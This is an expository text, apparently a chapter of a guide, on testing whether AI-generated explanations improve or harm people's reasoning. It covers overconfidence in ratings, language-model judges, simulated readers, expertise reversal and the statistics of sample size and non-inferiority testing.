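| | Correct before | Correct after working with the machine | Correct after working without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Trainees | 30% | 38% | 50% |

Everyone takes both tests without the machine. Both the experienced staff and the trainees score 12 points lower than they would have if they had never used it. The experienced staff have lost skill, which regular practice without the machine might prevent. The trainees have improved, but they have learned less than half of what they could have, and they need teaching. Comparing only their scores before and after would make this look like a success. A study that aims to isolate an explanation's effect should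 give the comparison group the machine's answers without the explanation.

If workers weren't tested before the machine arrived, a short refresher course may help explain poor scores on a later test. People usually relearn a skill faster than beginners learn it, so workers who recover within an hour or two had probably lost the skill, while those who progress like beginners may never have had it. A few warm-up questions are useful in any case, because some people who do badly at first may only be unused to working alone.

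## Ratings, language-model judges and simulated readers as substitutes for a test

A test with a comparison group, new cases and a week's delay is expensive, so developers often ask readers whether an explanation helped, have a language model grade it, or simulate its readers instead. These measures can replace a test only if explanations that score higher also leave people reasoning better.

### Why people overrate their understanding

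In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

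People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and in two of their studies it was about half a standard deviation. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Experts have the illusion too. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday topics.

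One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. People also seem to borrow a feeling of understanding from others. In an experiment reported by Brown University (2016), 257 volunteers read short descriptions of phenomena, with a reminder that a description is not an explanation. They still rated their own understanding higher when the text said that scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10 against 1.90). The difference is small, but readers may respond similarly to a machine that appears to know what it is doing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to find.

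An assessor might try to correct for the illusion by having readers explain the material before they rate their own understanding. This lowers their ratings, but the drop is hard to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found across three experiments that people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A lower rating therefore doesn't show which part of an explanation a reader failed to understand, and the reader's own written attempt to explain it is more useful.

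Ratings can be useful even when readers are overconfident. If everyone overrated their understanding by the same amount, the better explanation would still get the higher rating. It matters more whether readers feel any difference between a good explanation and a bad one.

### A wrong explanation that felt as good as a right one

In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022), 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, each watched one of two videos about force. Both videos were just over two minutes long and had the same pictures and speaker. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out.

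Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions before and after the video. Each question had two scientifically correct options and two that fitted the misconception, and the researchers scored the two kinds separately, from 0 to 1.

| | Correct video: before | Correct video: after | Wrong video: before | Wrong video: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
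| Misconceptions | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The wrong video nearly doubled people's misconception scores, yet people felt they had understood just as well as after the correct one. On a scale where 1 means the strongest belief that they had understood a good explanation, people averaged 1.66 after the wrong video and 1.71 after the correct one (p = 0.57). Given the spread of the answers, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so this is fairly good evidence that the ratings could not be used to tell the videos apart.

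The table also shows why the scoring matters. The score for correct knowledge hardly changed, so someone who counted only that would have concluded that the wrong video had no effect. People made the videos, and the comparison group watched a correct video rather than none, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a machine's explanation. But readers who can't detect an error in a video are unlikely to detect the same error in a chatbot's paragraph.

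### When people prefer the explanation that protects them less

Ratings can also favour the worse explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI suggested answers, 75% of which were right. It explained half of them with photographs of four meals it classed as similar, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal the AI's mistakes. For example, when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar meals were all plates of fries.

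The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the list and trusted it more, but the photographs protected them better when the AI was wrong.

| | Photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People accepted 52% of the wrong answers when they saw the list and 37% when they saw the photographs (p = 0.01). Each person saw only about three wrong answers of each kind, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results. A designer who relied on preferences would have chosen the list, which led to more overreliance.

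The trust ratings did match performance in one comparison. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than the 19 people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also right more often (74% against 68%). However, trust may rise with almost any explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they truthfully revealed the bias.

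A different shortcut is to ask people to predict the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with another 183 people, who saw the true fat content of each meal. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so their predictions did not reveal the difference that appeared when people made their own decisions. Preferences reversed, with 62% now choosing the photographs. The photographs happened to be the safer version, but one pair of explanations is not enough to tell whether preferences in such an exercise are generally a better guide.

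The researchers think the results differed because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can judge a meal by accepting the answer and skipping the explanation. They also had 11 people judge meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction exercise. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so researchers who use this method may see more careful reading than usual.

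### What people can say and what they can do

Being able to describe what they have learned does not guarantee that readers can use it, even though asking for a description seems more demanding than asking how much they understood. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control computer-simulated systems and then answer written questions about them. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk while they worked. Talking without instruction improved neither.

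Dienes and Berry (1997) note that people can also learn to recognise sequences that follow an artificial grammar without being able to state its rules fully. Some psychologists took such findings as evidence of two opposed kinds of learning, one conscious and one not, especially when the people who controlled a system best answered the fewest questions about it correctly. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) questioned that interpretation in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*. A simpler explanation could be that someone who quickly learns to keep a system on target sees little of how it behaves away from that target, and so knows less about it in general.

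In the Island Game, by contrast, people who described more of a rule's conditions chose the right move more often. This is probably because the game's rules concern things a player can see and count, while the behaviour of the simulated systems was harder to put into words. Even so, people often chose the right move in Island Game positions they could not explain.

The finding about verbal instruction matters most for an assessor, because an explanation is a form of verbal instruction. If an explanation teaches people to answer questions about a task but not to do it, grading their descriptions will make the explanation look successful. Descriptions are still worth collecting alongside a performance test, because in the experiment on building styles they pointed to misunderstandings that the scores on new buildings did not show.

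### How language models wrote and graded the circuit explanations

A language-model judge is a language model that scores explanations in place of people. It can score thousands of drafts in the time it takes to recruit one participant. In their circuit study, first posted in 2025, Ai and colleagues used such judges to help choose explanations and then tested the chosen ones on people.

The task was to find the one broken gate in each circuit. Batteries power a lightbulb through a network of numbered gates, and each gate passes on current only if it receives current from all its incoming cables. The broken gate keeps the bulb off. A person can add power at one of several labelled cables. If the bulb lights up, the broken gate is among those the added power bypasses. If it stays off, those gates are fine. The best first test splits the gates that could be broken as evenly as possible, because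 it rules out about half of them whether or not the bulb lights up.

The researchers scored each choice by how much information it would provide:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each circuit scored 1. With eight suspect gates in a row, a test in the middle splits the suspects four and four and scores 1. A test just after the first gate splits them one and seven but still scores 0.54. Someone who chose at random among the seven cables between the gates would average 0.80. The circuits in the study had branches, so their chance scores were different, but when poor choices score this high, there is limited room for an explanation to raise or lower scores.

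Hopper, a program that learns logical rules from examples, learned the strategy as five linked pieces of code. Two small language models specialised in programming translated the code into plain English. A larger model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined the translations into an explanation for people with no technical background. Those two larger models and a third, o3-mini, graded the explanations from 1 to 10. They were instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to compare each explanation with one written by an expert.

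The judges produced 3,024 scores for the circuit explanations. They generally preferred explanations based on the translated code to those a larger model had written without translations, and they preferred two translators to one. The researchers also had the same system explain the Island Game and merge sort. The judges scored these explanations higher than the hand-made ones from the earlier experiments and considered them more accessible and more educational. Nobody tested the new game and sorting explanations on people.

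An explanation could score highly and still contain a mistake. One explanation by DeepSeek R1 gave a method for choosing where to test a circuit: count the gates before and after each test point on the path to the bulb, then pick the point that divides them most evenly. This works for gates in a single row but can fail when the circuit branches. DeepSeek R1 rated its own explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it 6, and o3-mini rated it 9. The researchers had included o3-mini as a neutral judge because it wrote none of the explanations, so the highest score cannot be due to a judge preferring its own work. All three judges are models from early 2025, and today's much stronger models might well catch the mistake.

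The researchers therefore read the top quarter of the explanations themselves. For the second of the three lessons, which covers how a test divides the gates into two groups, they found that other high-scoring explanations ignored the circuit's structure. The one they chose also seems to contain an error. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and someone adds power to the cable leaving gate 1. The bulb will light up only if gate 1 is broken, so the test separates gate 1 from gates 2 and 3. The expert's explanation gives this answer. Under the chosen explanation, readers should separate out the gates that get all their power from the test point. No gate does, because gate 3 also gets power from gate 2, so a reader who followed the wording literally could not divide the gates.

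### What people learned from the highly rated explanations

After the three lessons, the 144 participants had to choose the best first test in each of 15 problems. Five problems were about circuits, five about finding a clog in a network of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems tested transfer, since halving the possibilities works for all three kinds.

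People who had studied the machine's explanations, the expert's explanations or only examples did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers had planned these comparisons in advance. The highly rated explanations therefore brought no demonstrable benefit, but with groups of 40 to 62 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

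Ai and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores do not predict how much people learn, but their evidence shows only that a high score was not enough to produce a measurable benefit. The study included no low-scoring explanations, which might have taught participants even less. Researchers would have to test explanations with a wide range of scores to find out whether scores predict learning. The paper also reports no scores for the expert's explanations, which the judges used as model answers, so it contains no case in which the judges preferred one explanation and people learned more from another.

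The expert's explanations did stand out in a later analysis that divided participants by how well they had done on their first trial. Among the 56 who had done better on that trial, those who read the expert's explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who saw only examples (p = 0.046), and 0.97 higher than those who read the machine's explanations (p = 0.038). The expert's advice for choosing a test is about 40 words long and amounts to making the smaller group as large as possible. The machine's version is around 300 words long and introduces four named strategies. The researchers suggest that this was too much for readers to take in for such a simple task, which fits their idea of a cognitive window, and that the judges' criteria did not penalise it.

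That is plausible, since the judges' instructions mentioned depth and detail, but the evidence is weak. The researchers looked for this effect only after the planned comparisons had found nothing, and the 56 people were spread over three groups, an average of fewer than 20 per group. A single trial is also a poor measure of ability, and the paper does not make clear whether that trial came before the lessons. If it came afterwards, the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter. When the strong starters were divided further by reading speed, the benefit appeared among slow readers in the list problems but among fast readers in the harder water problems. Chance tends to produce this kind of inconsistency. The paper does not separately compare the 88 weaker starters, who seem the most likely to be confused by an explanation.

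### Simulating the reader

Unlike a judge, which scores an explanation, a simulated reader tries to use it. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) simulates people who use tables of facts to predict an AI's answers, such as whether it will label a wine high or low quality.

They began by asking 20 university students to think aloud while making such predictions. Students sometimes saw importance scores, which show how much each fact mattered, and sometimes attributions, which also show which label it favoured. With attributions, everyone roughly added up the evidence for each label. With importance scores, they used several strategies:

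- Some looked at the most important facts and recalled wines with similar values.
- Some worked out which label each fact favoured and added up the scores.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores themselves, such as "type 1 if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol". This is a mistake, because a fact's importance depends on its value.

Others became confused and ignored the explanation. They went back to watching a few facts that seemed to separate the labels, as students without an explanation did.

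The researchers turned each strategy into a small program. Most of the programs work by remembering earlier cases. In simplified form, a remembered case has the weight

e^(−αd) / √t

where d is how different it is from the new case, t is how long ago the person saw it, and α sets how quickly similarity falls as the difference grows. The chance of predicting a label is that label's share of the total weight. Suppose the simulated reader remembers an identical wine from four steps ago, labelled high quality, and a wine from one step ago that is half as similar, labelled low quality. Both have a weight of 0.5, so the reader is equally likely to choose either label. Cases that are too old drop out of memory altogether. The strategy determines which facts count when the program compares two wines.

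Next, 335 people made predictions online, each with importance scores, attributions or no explanation, after another 165 were excluded for failing questions about how the display worked. For each set of 18 predictions, the researchers found the strategy and settings that best matched the person's answers, and compared the match with those of three standard machine-learning models. The table uses two measures, and lower is better on both. The first is the average error in predicting people's answers, where tossing a coin would score 0.69. The second also penalises models with more adjustable settings.

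| What people saw | Error: CoAX | Error: best alternative | With penalty: CoAX | With penalty: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX matched people's answers more closely than the simpler models did in all three conditions. With the penalty, its lead almost disappears in the first two conditions, and two of the simpler models do better in the condition with attributions, although the paper marks CoAX as the best fit.

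Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated groups of people, whose average accuracy in each condition closely followed that of the real participants (r = 0.988). The simulated people used the same mix of strategies and settings that the researchers had inferred from the real ones, so the match shows only that the model can reproduce results it was based on. To simulate how people would respond to a new kind of explanation, researchers would first have to find out how people read it. Students who are thinking aloud may not be typical, as the experiment with meals suggests.

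CoAX also simulates the wrong task for detecting harm. It simulates people predicting what the AI will say, and in the meal experiment, testing people on such predictions missed a difference in overreliance. In the apartment experiment, the formula that most helped people guess the model's prices did not help them correct a bad price. The researchers accept that CoAX would need extensions to cover real decisions, and that only studies with real people can support firm conclusions. They offer its results as hypotheses, for example that more facts make an AI harder to predict when people see no explanation, but not when they see attributions.

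Its most useful product may be the list of strategies. When people were shown importance scores, a strategy that ignores the scores was the best match for 22% to 35% of the sets of predictions, depending on the data. A strategy that mistakenly looks for patterns in the scores was the best match for 3% to 7%. An assessor who knows about these misreadings can write test questions to detect them.

### Using a substitute to screen explanations

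Rejecting a draft requires less evidence than approving one. If a judge points out a real error, the developer can fix or discard the draft without testing it on anyone. If the judge finds nothing wrong, the draft may still contain an error, or it may be accurate and still make people reason worse.

In an invented example of a useful screen, a developer has 100 drafts, 20 of them harmful, and a judge rejects 14 of the harmful drafts and 16 of the others. Of the 70 that remain, 6 are harmful, so the risk that a draft is harmful has fallen from 20% to about 9%. This saves a good deal of testing, but the risk is still too high to release a draft untested if the explanation matters. A judge that rejected 30 drafts at random would on average leave 14 harmful ones among the 70, keeping the risk at 20%. The circuit study does not show which of these two judges its language models resemble.

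The more drafts a developer generates before choosing the highest-scoring one, the more likely that draft is to have a quality the judge overrates, such as detail or confidence. The developer can reduce this risk by using the judge only to remove faulty drafts, then choosing at random among the rest for the test with people. This is an inference from how selection works, and no published standard requires this procedure.

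Readers' ratings can show that people find an explanation confusing or tiresome and will probably skip it. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, never to replace them, and the experiments with videos and meals support this advice. Simulated readers can help researchers choose which misreadings to test for, and written descriptions can help explain a poor test result. None of these measures can establish whether an explanation is harmful.

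An assessor could rely more on a substitute after checking its scores against people's performance. This would mean testing a range of explanations on people, including some that the substitute scored low, to see whether the scores track the explanations' effects on performance. Ten explanations would be a small sample, since the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The result would apply only to similar readers and tasks, and the assessor would have to repeat the check after changing the judge or its instructions.

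## Choosing participants and deciding from the numbers

The same explanation can help beginners and hold back people who already know the task. An assessor therefore has to test people who resemble the intended readers, and enough of them to support a verdict.

### When help for beginners hinders experts

Psychologists call this pattern the expertise reversal effect. Teaching techniques that work well with inexperienced learners can lose their benefit with more experienced ones, or even do harm (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003, *The expertise reversal effect*). The usual reason given is redundancy. A beginner needs the explanation to make sense of an example, but an experienced learner can do so from memory. The experienced learner still has to read the explanation and match it to what they know, which takes up working memory.

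*Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* gives an example in which extra text alongside animations helped novices, but experts did better without it. The evidence for this effect is thinner and less consistent than its name suggests. The review *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* concludes that presenting the same content twice hinders learners with high prior knowledge, but only four studies address this. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* calls the findings contradictory and describes a study in which worked examples of mathematical argument were most effective for students who already knew more, perhaps because they could tell what was relevant. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (2021), Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues pooled 8,776 results and found that, on average, prior knowledge barely predicted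 how much people gained, though the relationship varied widely between studies. An assessor should therefore expect prior knowledge to matter, but can't assume that experts are always the ones who do worse.

"Expertise" here means knowledge of one narrow task, which the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* distinguishes from high-level professional expertise. A senior doctor may be a beginner at interpreting a particular model's output, so job titles and years of training are poor ways to sort participants.

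### Novices and experts with a robot teammate

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found signs of a reversal with a machine's explanations. Thirty people aged 18 to 23 built a house of 89 parts in the computer game Minecraft, first alone and then three times with a robot that could gather and craft materials but not build. They thought each round used a different robot, but only the explanation changed. In one round they got no explanation, in another they saw a short text stating the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and in the third they saw a decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions under which the robot chose each action.

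Participants' times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers labelled 17 people experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the short text than with the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and they were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so the explanations took up their attention and gave them little information.

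The tree did improve understanding. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it. They predicted the robot's behaviour better with the tree than without an explanation. People who built with the robot also considered it more intelligent and a better teammate when they saw the tree. An assessor who measured only understanding or ratings would have chosen the tree, even though it did not make novices faster and probably slowed experts down.

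But the evidence for a reversal is weak. The researchers divided people into experts and novices after looking at the data, although they based the split on times recorded before anyone saw an explanation. They then tested each group separately, which does not show that the explanations affected the two groups differently. The experts' slowdown is only just significant, with a p-value of about 0.045 calculated from the published test statistic. The experiment also measured speed while the explanation was on the screen, not what people learned from it.

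### Prior beliefs and the patterns people find

Prior knowledge affects which pattern people find as well as how much help they need. In the experiment with "indoor" and "outdoor" robots, feet and antennae were equally reliable clues. The table shows how the 407 students sorted new robots afterwards, as reported in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2013).

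| Sorted new robots by | Nonsense names, studied | Nonsense names, explained | Meaningful names, studied | Meaningful names, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 36% | 32% | 30% | 61% |
| Antennae | 21% | 60% | 16% | 30% |
| Overall similarity | 42% | 7% | 50% | 7% |

Explaining strengthened the effect of the names and also narrowed the search. Among students who found one pattern, those who had explained were less likely to find the other. A second experiment, with 554 people and four patterns, gave the same result.

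In a third experiment, the pattern that fitted the names was visible on only six of the eight robots, while the other pattern was visible on all eight. People who explained and had meaningful names still relied on the pattern that fitted the names more than any other group did. Williams and Lombrozo warn that asking students to explain could strengthen a misconception if they haven't yet seen enough evidence against it.

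These people produced their own explanations, but the results suggest a precaution for testing machine-generated ones. Before the test, the assessor can ask participants how they would decide a few cases and note any false beliefs that the explanation might seem to confirm. The test can't reveal that kind of harm if participants don't share the intended readers' beliefs.

### Whom to recruit and whom to exclude

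If an explanation raises novices' scores by 8 points and lowers experts' by 4, its average effect is zero in a sample with two experts for every novice. The assessor should therefore give everyone a short test of the task beforehand, decide what score separates novices from experts before seeing any results, and randomly choose who in each group sees the explanation. The experiments above support this procedure, but no published standard requires it.

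Excluding people is safest when it depends only on what they did before seeing any study material, as in the Island Game study. Excluding them for what they do afterwards is riskier, because the explanation can influence who remains. In the circuit study, Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded six who spent more than two minutes per problem on average. Excluding six people can't have changed the results much, but an explanation that confuses people may also slow them down, so a rule like this could remove some of the people the explanation harmed.

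Suppose 50 people read an explanation, and it confuses ten of them so badly that they fail an attention check and are excluded. The other 40 score 75% on average, against 70% for people who saw only examples, so the explanation seems to help by 5 points. But if the ten excluded people averaged 40%, the average for all 50 is 68%, and the explanation lowered scores by 2 points. Researchers should include everyone assigned to a group in the main analysis and report any filtered analysis beside it.

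A statistical adjustment for starting scores reduces noise without excluding people who started unusually high or low. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by about a third.

### Three verdicts

A test estimates the explanatory effect with some uncertainty, usually shown as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Three verdicts are possible about harm:

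- Harm shown means that the whole interval lies below zero.
- No harm shown means that the interval includes zero. The explanation may be harmless, or the test may have been too small to tell.
- Harm above a stated size ruled out means that the interval lies entirely above the largest loss the assessor is willing to tolerate.

The last verdict comes from a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They decide in advance on the largest loss they would tolerate, called the margin, and test whether the data are incompatible with a loss that large. Using the test for explanations is an extrapolation from medical practice. The table applies it to invented results, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

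| 95% interval for the effect, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −12 to −2 | Harm shown |
| −9 to +3 | No harm shown, but a loss above 5 points remains possible |
| −3 to +5 | Loss above 5 points ruled out |
| −4 to −1 | Harm shown, but a loss above 5 points ruled out |

The second row is the easiest to misread because it shows no statistically significant harm, yet people may still have lost 9 points.

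### How many people it takes

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 29 people per group, as in the Island Game, the result is 0.74 standard deviations. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test would reliably detect only gains or losses of about 15 points or more.

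Real effects may be much smaller. In the meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl, teachers' explanations improved learning by 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting a loss of that size would take about 610 people per group, and a test with 29 per group would have only about a 9% chance of detecting it. In a test that small, a difference has to exceed about 0.53 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant result probably exaggerates the effect.

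Ruling out a small loss takes large samples too. If people get a share p of the cases right without the explanation, and the margin is Δ, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

For a baseline of 60% and a margin of 5 points, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0025, or about 1,500 answers. This assumes that the explanation has no effect. If it lowers accuracy by 2 points, the assessor needs about 4,200 answers to distinguish that loss from a loss of 5 points.

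It may seem that 75 people answering 20 questions each would supply the 1,500 answers. But someone who has misunderstood the rule will make the same mistake repeatedly, so their twentieth answer adds less information than the first answer from somebody new. If any two answers from one person have a correlation of r, and each person gives m answers, the total has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

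With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the assessor needs about 4,400 answers, or nearly 220 people per group. Doubling the test to 40 questions reduces this only to about 185 people. No number of questions would bring it below 150, so adding people usually helps more than lengthening the test.

### Several tests and subgroups chosen afterwards

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

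The Island Game had three types of question, and Ai and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. Multiplying the p-values by three raises the one for two-move wins from 0.028 to 0.084 and the one for three-move wins from 0.005 to 0.015. The benefit on two-move wins is then no longer significant, though the fall in three-move wins still is. A milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, gives 0.042 for the benefit, so it would remain significant. Ai and colleagues used this kind of correction in the circuit study. Neither method resolves the doubt about whether the 0.005 comes from comparing the two groups.

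Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms, but it also makes real harm harder to detect. It seems reasonable to declare an explanation harmful only if the result stays significant after correction, and to treat a result that is significant only before correction as a reason to test again. An assessor who will approve an explanation only if every group passes a non-inferiority test needs no correction for that decision, because one lucky result isn't enough to get a harmful explanation approved.

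Subgroups chosen after seeing the results create a larger problem, because nobody can count the tests. A researcher can divide people by age, starting score, reading speed or combinations of these, and stop when a difference is significant. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. In the circuit study, the benefit of expert-written text for participants with high starting scores was found this way, and Ai and colleagues rightly label it exploratory. Such a finding is a good reason to run another experiment with that subgroup named in advance.

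To claim that an explanation affects novices and experts differently, the assessor has to test the difference between the two effects. If each subgroup contains half of the sample, this difference is twice as uncertain as the overall effect, so detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With 30 participants, Paleja and colleagues could have detected only a very large difference.

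### How much loss to tolerate

Some loss of accuracy can be acceptable if the explanation brings another benefit, such as faster decisions. If the benefit is worth s per case and a wrong decision costs c, the explanation breaks even when accuracy falls by s/c. For example, an explanation that saves €1 of working time per case can lower accuracy by up to 5 percentage points before it loses money if a mistake costs €20, but only by half a point if a mistake costs €200. If the explanation's only purpose is to improve people's judgement, no other benefit can make up for a loss of accuracy, and its developer should have to show that it improves judgement.

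The assessor should set the margin before collecting data. Otherwise it is tempting to choose one just wide enough for the explanation to pass.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. Ruling out a half-point loss from a 60% baseline would take about 150,000 independent answers per group, which hardly anyone could collect. Where even a loss that small would be unacceptable, a feasible test can show serious harm but can't establish that an explanation is safe enough. The assessor should report this limit plainly and look for another safeguard, such as a second person who checks the riskiest cases without seeing the explanation.

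### A sample report

This report continues the earlier example of a model that decides which insurance claims to inspect. The report's insurer, participants and figures are all invented.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Explanation | One page that gives the rule "inspect claims above €5,000" and applies it to 12 past claims |
| Readers | Trainee and experienced clerks, separated by a test of claims inspection with a pass mark set in advance |
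| Comparison | The same 12 claims with the right answers but no explanation, assigned at random within each type of clerk |
| Test | A week later, without the explanation or the model, on ten new claims that fit the rule and ten exceptions |
| Participants | 880 clerks, with 220 in each of four groups; between 9 and 14 more per group missed the test, and the assessor excluded nobody |
| Tolerable loss | 6 points on ordinary claims and 0.5 on exceptions, because the rule saves €3 of time per claim and a mistake costs €50 on an ordinary claim and €600 on an exception |
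| Analysis | Intervals corrected for four comparisons, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers |

| Clerks and claims | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Effect in points (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, ordinary claims | 68% | 74% | +6 (+1.3 to +10.7) | Benefit shown |
| Trainees, exceptions | 58% | 46% | −12 (−17.1 to −6.9) | Harm shown |
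| Experienced, ordinary claims | 80% | 79% | −1 (−5.2 to +3.2) | Loss above 6 points ruled out |
| Experienced, exceptions | 72% | 69% | −3 (−7.7 to +1.7) | No harm shown, but a loss above 0.5 points remains possible |

One claim in ten is an exception. At that rate, the explanation raises trainees' overall accuracy from 67.0% to 71.2%, but on balance it costs the insurer about €1.50 per claim. The insurer saves €3.00 in time and €2.70 from fewer mistakes on ordinary claims, but loses €7.20 from more mistakes on exceptions.

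Trainees should not receive this version. The test is inconclusive for experienced clerks, and no affordable test could rule out a half-point loss on exceptions. The developer should add the exceptions to the page, and the insurer should automatically send claims from frequent claimants to a second clerk. The new version needs a new test with different participants. These results do not cover clerks who see the model's answer while they decide, or what clerks remember after more than a week.
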